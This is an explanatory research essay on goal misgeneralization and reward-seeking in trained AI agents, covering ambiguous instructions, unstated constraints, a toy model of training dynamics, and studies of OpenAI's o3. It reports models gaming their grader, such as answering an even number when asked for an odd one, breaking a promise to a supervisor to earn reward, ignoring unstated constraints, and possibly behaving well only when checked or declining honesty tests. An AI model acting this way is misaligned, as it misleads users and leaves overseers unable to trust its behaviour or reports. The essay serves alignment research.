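An instruction specifies some features of the goal, and training has to determine the rest. "Fetch the key" leaves open how fast to move and what to do about a vase in the way. Even the word "key" means nothing to a network until training links it to something.

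### Two readings that earn the same reward

Let a reading $m$ be a rule that takes a scene $v$ and an instruction $l$ and gives the set of outcomes $m(v,l)$ that count as success. Reward can't distinguish two readings if

$$m_1(v,l)=m_2(v,l)\quad\text{for every pair }(v,l)\text{ in training.}$$

Making the policy depend on the instruction doesn't remove this ambiguity. Two policies can distinguish all the instructions that occur in a scene and still interpret them differently.

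In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both under every condition available in training. They prove that ambiguous training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective in new conditions. The proof assumes that the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and that the wrong objective leads to very bad results outside training by the standard of the intended one. The result doesn't establish how likely this is, and it doesn't cover methods that reliably favour some optimal agents over others.

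In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose one over another. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine the choice, which they call "implicit goal conditioning". If they are right, such features can still control whatever part of the goal the instruction leaves open, even when the policy follows the instruction.

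### Preferences that depend on the random seed

Chance can also determine which reading of a goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. It then usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which suggests that it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in that test. The agent saw a shrunken image in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it.

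Their first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it, while others still went for the gem. Both groups included agents that navigated competently.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute much of this to how the agents receive colour. A screen image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on red will have trouble seeing a green line, so it goes to the gem. To test this, they trained another 100 agents against black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for a little over half of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem ($R^2=0.56$).

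Many agents seem to have learned something like "bright in the green channel", which isn't quite a colour or a shape, so "colour or shape?" was partly the wrong question. Someone listing the possible meanings of "yellow line" would probably not think of this one or test for it. The channels don't explain everything, though. Agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel against black, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

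Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three color channels. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who tested a few dozen agents trained this way would probably have missed that preference. The mazes were tiny and had no written instructions, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that the environment may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations.

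### Red keys and metal keys

The same ambiguity can arise within an instruction. Suppose a robot learns "fetch the red key" in rooms with two keys, where the red key is always metal and the other is always blue plastic. The robot could then take "red" to mean red, metal, both or either. The table shows how often it would fetch the right key under each reading, if it picks at random when both keys or neither fits.

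| Keys in the room | Red | Metal | Red and metal | Red or metal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal, blue plastic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red metal, blue metal | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red plastic, blue plastic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red plastic, blue metal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding a thousand more nouns does not settle what "red" means if all the red objects are metal and all the blue ones are plastic. The robot must read both words of "red cup" to tell a red cup from a red spoon or a blue cup, but it earns full reward whether it takes "red" to mean "red", "metal", "red or metal", or "red and metal". Blue metal objects rule out "metal" and "red or metal", but designers need red plastic objects to rule out "red and metal". Putting red plastic objects next to blue metal ones penalizes all three wrong readings at once.

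These objects also have to appear often enough, because a policy that follows the wrong interpretation of the instruction loses almost no average reward if they are rare. However, in the game with keys and chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained only on levels that separate the two goals did not perform capably on ordinary levels.

Designers may not need a plastic version of every red object. Hill and colleagues' agents could combine familiar colour and shape words in new ways, so a policy that learns what "red" means from red plastic cups might also apply it to keys. Software could also give simulated objects random colours and materials, which would separate colour from material even if no one suspected that a policy might confuse them. But this works only for features that the software varies.

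The other words an agent learns can influence how it interprets an instruction, even when they don't change the reward. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* describes an experiment with a made-up word, "dax". During training, "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never saw black things or pencils in any other context. In the test, it had to choose between a pencil in a new colour and a black object with a new shape. Agents that had also learned eight colour words chose by colour, whether or not they had learned eight shape words too. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words chose by shape.

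The reward for "dax" fit both readings in all three cases, so the other words must have changed which one was easier for the agent to learn. A large vocabulary can help with an ambiguous word, but it can also make the wrong reading more likely. A thousand nouns, which mostly name kinds of object, might encourage an agent to interpret the word by shape when the designers meant colour, and would do little to favour "red" over "metal".

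### Conditions that always held

Instructions leave some parts of a goal unstated. People who ask for a key expect the rest of the room to stay undamaged, but they rarely say so. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) organizes 290 household preferences that a robot may have to infer, such as whether to fill a cup halfway or completely and whether to clean a surface before putting things on it.

Suppose the full reward is 1 for fetching the key, minus a penalty for each broken object. If the training rooms contain nothing fragile, the penalty never applies, and a policy that would avoid breaking a vase gets the same reward as one that wouldn't. More errands in such rooms would not change this, so training has to include vases that are in the way.

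The training also needs a judge that detects breakage. Suppose the direct route to the key takes 10 steps and knocks over a vase, while a detour takes 20. With a discount factor of 0.99, a judge that checks only for the key gives the direct route a discounted reward of about 0.90 and the detour about 0.82, so training teaches the robot to break the vase. This is a wrongly specified reward, not goal misgeneralization. A pretrained judge has an advantage over a simple reward program because it might penalize the breakage, but only if it can see the damage and its rubric allows the penalty.

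In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a robot infers unstated conditions from the state of the room. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases. The vases are intact even though Alice has been living among them, which would be unlikely if she didn't care about them. The robot infers that she does care and goes around them. The method assumes that the robot already knows how its actions affect the world and that people have hand-coded the relevant features, which the paper calls unrealistic.

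Incomplete requests are common in real use. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports that in 56% of sampled coding sessions, the user's first request did not cover everything the task turned out to require.

Current language-model agents are poor at filling such gaps. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each with full instructions and in versions that left something vague or missing. The table shows the results for changes to the constraints, such as which files the agent may access.

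| Constraints | Finishes the task | Respects the constraints | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents finished as many tasks without the constraints as with them, and they seldom asked for clarification. The last row is a little unfair to them, since the test enforces rules that nobody told them and that they may have had no way of knowing. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) used 205 scenarios in which an agent could discover the unstated constraints by exploring, but the best of 16 models still passed only 48.3% of the scenarios.

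### What pretrained language contributes

One reply is that modern policies don't learn words from reward alone. A pretrained language model has been trained on many sentences about red apples, red paint and red plastic toys, so it already distinguishes red from metal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on something like this when they argue that a written sentence can settle whether colour or shape matters. Friedl and colleagues' result is compatible with this reply, because pretraining may be what makes a training method favour one optimal policy over another.

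Some experiments support the reply. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same statements about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other by a fondness for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data fit both values, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

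A model can represent the right feature and still not use it. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule (for example, the main verb ends in "-ing") and a superficial one (the sentence contains "the"). Models pretrained on relatively little text could usually learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one that fit. When both fit, only the model pretrained on about 30 billion words showed any consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and even that model often chose the superficial one. Today's models train on far more text, which should help.

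*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when training rewards both readings equally. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew for profit. Each model first trained on documents describing one of these motives, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, models trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

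These preferences were easy to overturn. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured price cut the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Designers who know what to correct may therefore need only a few examples, such as red plastic keys. But a judge with a slight bias towards the wrong reading could shift the preferences just as much in the wrong direction.

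The effect was also weaker with reinforcement learning. In a different model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised training on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models trained this second way mostly chose the cheapest crew, whichever documents they had trained on. When a model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

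These results probably understate how well the meaning of an ordinary word would survive. A model has far more experience with "red" than with a fictional charter, and the preference for low prices may come from pretraining. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions with only one random seed. Still, when two readings earn equal reward, the reward does not stop a policy from drifting away from the ordinary one. A policy that starts with the right meaning may keep it, but its movements could come to depend on the shine of metal if that is easier to detect.

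Pretraining will probably help less with unstated conditions, because no word in the instruction cues them. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, the models read about all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. The models learned those five fully. Reading about the other two raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

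## Goals that earn reward in every task

A proxy goal such as "go right" stops earning reward once enough instructions require going left. But some goals earn reward in every task, however many tasks the designers add. The clearest example is getting the judge's approval, because all the reward comes from the judge. A policy that aims for a high score from the judge will do well on any new task.

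Such a policy has to read its instruction, because the judge compares the outcome with the instruction. It would even pass a swapped-instruction test. If it were told to lift the plate instead of the mug, it would lift the plate, because that is what the judge would now accept. The policy is therefore consistent with the argument's first three premises but is a counterexample to the fourth, that a policy has the intended goal if it uses its instruction.

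### What more tasks can't remove

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann made this point about training in general in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They accept that training on a wider range of tasks breaks many of the accidental correlations behind failures like CoinRun's. But they are concerned about goals that correlate with reward across most tasks, because a wider range will continue to reinforce them.

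A goal can earn reward in every task if the reward is wrong in the same way in every task. For example, a front-view camera made Cachet and colleagues' humanoid seem to be holding a distant box. If rewards for ten thousand tasks were based on that camera's view, the goal "make it look right from the front" would earn reward in all of them.

A policy could also come to value the feedback itself, such as the number that the judge records. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann note that this can happen even when the reward contains no mistakes, because interfering with how the score is produced can bring a high score under any reward function.

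Their remaining example is acquiring resources, which is a means to many ends. Many real tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce acquiring them until the policy pursues them for their own sake. Two small cases are Shah and colleagues' agent, which kept gathering shields after the monsters had died, and the mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game, which collects keys it doesn't need.

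Designers can do more about useful means than about approval. Suppose a room contains a key, a locked door, a chair and a window. Going straight to the chair or the window takes 10 steps. Fetching the key first adds 10 steps to a trip to the chair, the window or the door. With an accurate judge and a discount factor of 0.99, four policies would earn the following rewards.

| Policy | "Open the locked door" | "Sit on the chair" | "Go to the window and leave the key alone" |
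|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches the key and opens the door | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetches the key, then follows the instruction | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Does whatever the judge will accept | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A policy that always fetches the key loses a little reward in the chair task and fails the window task. No instruction could penalize the policy in the last row this way. Even if designers wrote "ignore the judge and do what we mean", the judge would score that task too, and the policy would do whatever earned a good score.

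### How a rare habit spreads

Training won't necessarily produce a goal just because that goal earns full reward. Several researchers have used ideas from population genetics to work out which habits grow during reinforcement learning. The Price equation relates the change in a trait's average level to its covariance with fitness, so a trait can spread merely because individuals with it tend to reproduce more. In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of fitness is an attempt's advantage, or how much better it scored than other attempts at the same task.

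*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Each action also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but absent from the reward function. The trait became more common during training when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

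The starting frequency matters as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers GRPO, a training method that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $\pi$ of attempts and has an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch of training adds

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot\pi\cdot\bar A$$

to the logarithm of its weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour found in 20% of attempts therefore gains 20 times as much per batch as an equally advantageous one found in 1%. The report's developers found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted how behaviours changed more accurately than starting frequency alone. They also found that reinforcement learning could change those frequencies dramatically.

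Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what the judge or grader rewards, even where that differs from what users or developers want. It is probably rare in most models at first, so by this formula it should start out growing slowly. Training on diverse tasks could offset this slow start, because every task can reinforce reward-seeking.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) builds a mathematical model of this possibility. It sorts a policy's attempts in each environment into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that don't. Let $p_i$ be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt in environment $i$, $S_i$ the average reward of such attempts, and $L_i$ the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

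$$R_i=p_iS_i+(1-p_i)L_i.$$

$S_i$ is the "reward-seeking skill", and $L_i$ is the "local skill", which comes from habits that work in that environment and may be useless elsewhere. The model describes how training changes these three quantities.

1. If $S_i>L_i$, there is a positive skill gap, and training raises $p_i$. If $S_i<L_i$, training lowers it.
2. Both skills improve with practice. Each improves faster the more often the policy uses it, so a policy that rarely seeks reward is slow to get better at it.
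3. Progress in one environment can carry over to others. The tendency to seek reward, the skill at seeking it and the local skill can each transfer to a different degree.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can beat local habits either by starting with a lead in skill that they are too slow to close, or by starting level and improving faster. Adding similar environments doesn't change the form of the equations, but it speeds up the learning of whatever transfers between environments. Reward-seeking then improves with practice in every environment, while a habit that doesn't transfer improves only with practice in its own.

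A simplified case shows how many environments this takes. Suppose reward-seeking transfers perfectly between $N$ environments, local skills don't transfer at all, and the skill gap stays at $\Delta$ until local skills close it after a time $T$. While reward-seeking is rare, its probability grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx kN\Delta\,p^2,$$

where $k$ is the learning speed. The square appears because a rare behaviour supplies few examples to learn from, and because a given push on its log-odds changes a small probability very little. Starting from $p_0$, the solution is

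$$\frac1p=\frac1{p_0}-kN\Delta t.$$

Reward-seeking becomes common before the gap closes if

$$N>\frac{1}{k\Delta T\,p_0}.$$

With $k\Delta T=0.5$, a policy that starts out seeking reward in 1% of its attempts needs more than 200 environments, and one that starts at 0.1% needs more than 2,000.

*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. In its simulations of the full model, the critical diversity also rises as the starting probability falls, and the relation is close to a straight line on log-log axes. This held when the simulated environments differed from one another and skills transferred better between similar ones. So in the model, enough diversity can produce reward-seeking even when its starting probability is low.

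The result depends on a number of assumptions:

- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, and a single number describes how strong the tendency is in each environment.
- A policy can eventually earn full reward with or without reward-seeking.
- Practice at a task without reward-seeking doesn't improve the attempts that do involve it, or the other way round. The post calls this "probably pretty unrealistic".
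- Effects that transfer from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all the environments at once, with no progression from easy to hard.
- Reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average, and transfers at least as well as local skills do.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. If thinking about the grader doesn't help a policy score higher, adding environments won't make training favour such thinking. The post doesn't test any of this on a real model. It proposes fine-tuning language models to have known skill gaps and starting tendencies, then training them on larger and smaller sets of environments to see whether the larger sets allow a weaker tendency to become dominant.

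A later framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, similarly predicts that more varied training, with the amount of computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces the framework as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

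Fixing the amount of computation matters because adding environments would otherwise also add training. The simplified case suggests why the prediction might hold even with computation fixed. If each of $N$ environments gets $1/N$ of the training, a local skill takes $N$ times as long to develop, while every attempt in every environment helps develop a strategy that transfers perfectly. Greater variety then helps reward-seeking by slowing the local skills that compete with it, provided that training lasts long enough for a rare tendency to grow.

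### Evidence from a training run

Reward-seeking occurs in trained models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of an OpenAI model from late in a training run focused on capabilities. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained metadata, apparently left there by accident, showing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

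An example like this can't show how common the behaviour is, and a model may act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and measured how much the behaviour changed. They fine-tuned the model on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks that treated a claim about what the grader likes as true. Stating the claim in a prompt would be unreliable, because models can be suspicious of what prompts tell them.

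Suppose the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, and the model starts to use more of them. It might be seeking reward. But it might also have concluded that users like list comprehensions, or the documents may just have brought them to mind. To separate these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another authority, such as the user or the leadership of OpenAI. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the other authority prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce $f$:

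$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $G$ stands for the grader's preference and $D$ for the other authority's. A model that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that ignores both has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the other authority has a gap of −100. Documents that merely bring list comprehensions to mind should affect both copies about equally, so that effect cancels out.

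The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. On three neutral features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow over the run. Gaps between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader stayed small, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. According to the documents for one copy, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

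| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded training had improved it.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the authority it had been trained to please. They also tested a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Its average grader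 gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar modification of another model, Kimi K2.5, had a much smaller effect, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less thoroughly.

A model can exploit a flawed reward without being a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to mark difficult software tests as skipped without any belief about a grader. A reward-seeker could also behave well as long as it believes good behaviour scores best.

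*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that any such test has to change what a model believes about its oversight, and that other techniques may do this much better than invented documents. One option that takes less effort is to write a belief about the grader into the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. This wouldn't work well for beliefs that a model acts on without stating them.

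The result also may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always increase reward-seeking.

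The o3 study also doesn't test the prediction about diversity. It compares versions of one model trained for different lengths of time, without varying the number of environments. The growing gap could come from the range of tasks in the run, from flaws in their graders, or just from more training. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same amount of training, one on a few environments and the other on many, and compare their grader gaps.

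### Following instructions also works everywhere

The best reply to this worry is that following instructions also earns reward in every task. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its analysis applies to any pattern of thought that helps in enough of the training environments. If "follows the instruction" replaces "seeks reward", the same equations predict that diversity will favour obedience over local habits. Diversity helps both strategies, so the toy model gives no reason to expect diversity alone to favour reward-seeking over obedience.

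Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reaches a compatible conclusion about motivations in general. A single goal that applies in all contexts may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more circumstances. But a combination of narrower motivations can earn just as much reward, and so can an AI that seeks reward only as a means to some long-term aim. When they do, other properties determine which one training produces. The essay calls it far from certain that reward-seeking or anything like it will arise, partly because some training techniques can help well-intentioned motivations earn nearly as much reward.

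**Starting tendency.** A language model that has already learned to follow instructions usually starts out obeying far more often than it seeks reward. Suppose such a model follows its instruction in 60% of attempts, seeks reward in 0.5%, and relies on local habits in the rest. If obedience and reward-seeking have the same average advantage, the Beam formula adds 120 times as much log-weight to obedience per batch as to reward-seeking. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes this kind of "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's existing tendencies affect how reinforcement learning changes it.

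An agent trained from random weights, like Baumli and colleagues', initially has no beliefs about a judge. It could still learn to make things look right to the camera, but only as a habit that wouldn't adapt if the judge changed. Language models are pretrained on a great deal of text about graders, tests and rewards, so the pretraining that helps an agent understand its instructions also makes reward-seeking possible.

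With a perfectly accurate judge, the obedient policy and the reward-seeking one earn the same reward. But if the judge rejects the intended outcome and accepts a different one in a share $e$ of tasks, the obedient policy earns at most $1-e$, while a reward-seeking policy that perfectly predicts the judge earns 1.

This gap can eventually outweigh a head start. Once nearly all attempts follow the instruction, obedience no longer scores above the average, so training stops reinforcing it. Reward-seeking still scores higher by $e$. In the simplified model above, with $e$ as the skill gap, the time reward-seeking takes to become common is proportional to $1/(e\,p_0)$. Reducing the judge's exploitable errors from 2% to 0.2% of tasks makes this take ten times as long, and so does reducing the starting tendency $p_0$ to a tenth. Either may be enough to keep reward-seeking rare until training ends,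 but a small error rate doesn't remove the pressure toward it.

Whether a judge's errors vary between tasks matters as well as how often they occur. If the judge always makes the same mistake, a mostly obedient policy can learn a single exception, such as turning the box towards the camera. If the mistakes differ from task to task, the policy would need a separate exception for each, and working out what the judge will accept becomes more useful. Adding thousands of unchecked tasks could therefore increase the advantage of reward-seeking even if the judge's error rate stayed the same.

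Obedience carries over to a new task if the policy understands the new instruction. Reward-seeking carries over if the policy can predict what the new task's judge will reward, which is easier when the same model judges every task. Using several judges would make it harder to exploit any one judge's quirks, though a capable policy might still infer which judge it faces. No published experiment seems to have compared how well obedience and reward-seeking transfer.

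Thinking about a judge also takes up part of a model's reasoning, and it earns no extra reward when the instruction already makes clear what counts as success. A limit on the length of reasoning, or a small penalty for it, might then favour following the instruction. But when the instruction is vague and the hidden rubric is detailed, guessing what the rubric contains could be well worth the extra reasoning.

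### Alike while the judge is accurate

In tasks where the judge accepts exactly what the designers intended, the two strategies earn the same reward. Both read the instruction, adapt when it changes, and produce the same outcome, so adding even ten thousand more such tasks wouldn't give either one a higher reward.

Tasks where the judge is wrong do distinguish the obedient policy from the reward-seeking one, but they give the reward-seeking policy more reward. Suppose the designers correct the judge by adding a second camera, so that the humanoid has to hold the box to get its reward. The obedient policy continues to hold the box, and the reward-seeking policy starts to hold it because it now expects the judge to notice if it doesn't. The designers see the fault disappear, although the policy's goal has not changed. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may in this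 way change only a model's beliefs about what earns reward.

The difference can then show when nobody is grading. An obedient robot keeps following instructions in a home without a judge. Redwood Research considers it ambiguous what a reward-seeker would do there, but suggests that it may well keep acting as though it were in training. In that case it would remain useful as long as it thought a grader might be involved, and would be least reliable when it was confident that no one would check.

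Redwood's essay proposes "honest tests" to detect reward-seekers. Developers would truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should take the offer, even if it knows the developers may then decide not to deploy it. But it has to believe the offer is real, and it may instead expect the developers to step in and penalize it.

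Training a model until it passes these tests could make matters worse. The model may learn not to believe the offer. Training could also favour what the essay calls an influence-seeker, which will give up reward now to keep its influence over how the AI behaves in future. Such a model would decline the offer, as an obedient one would.
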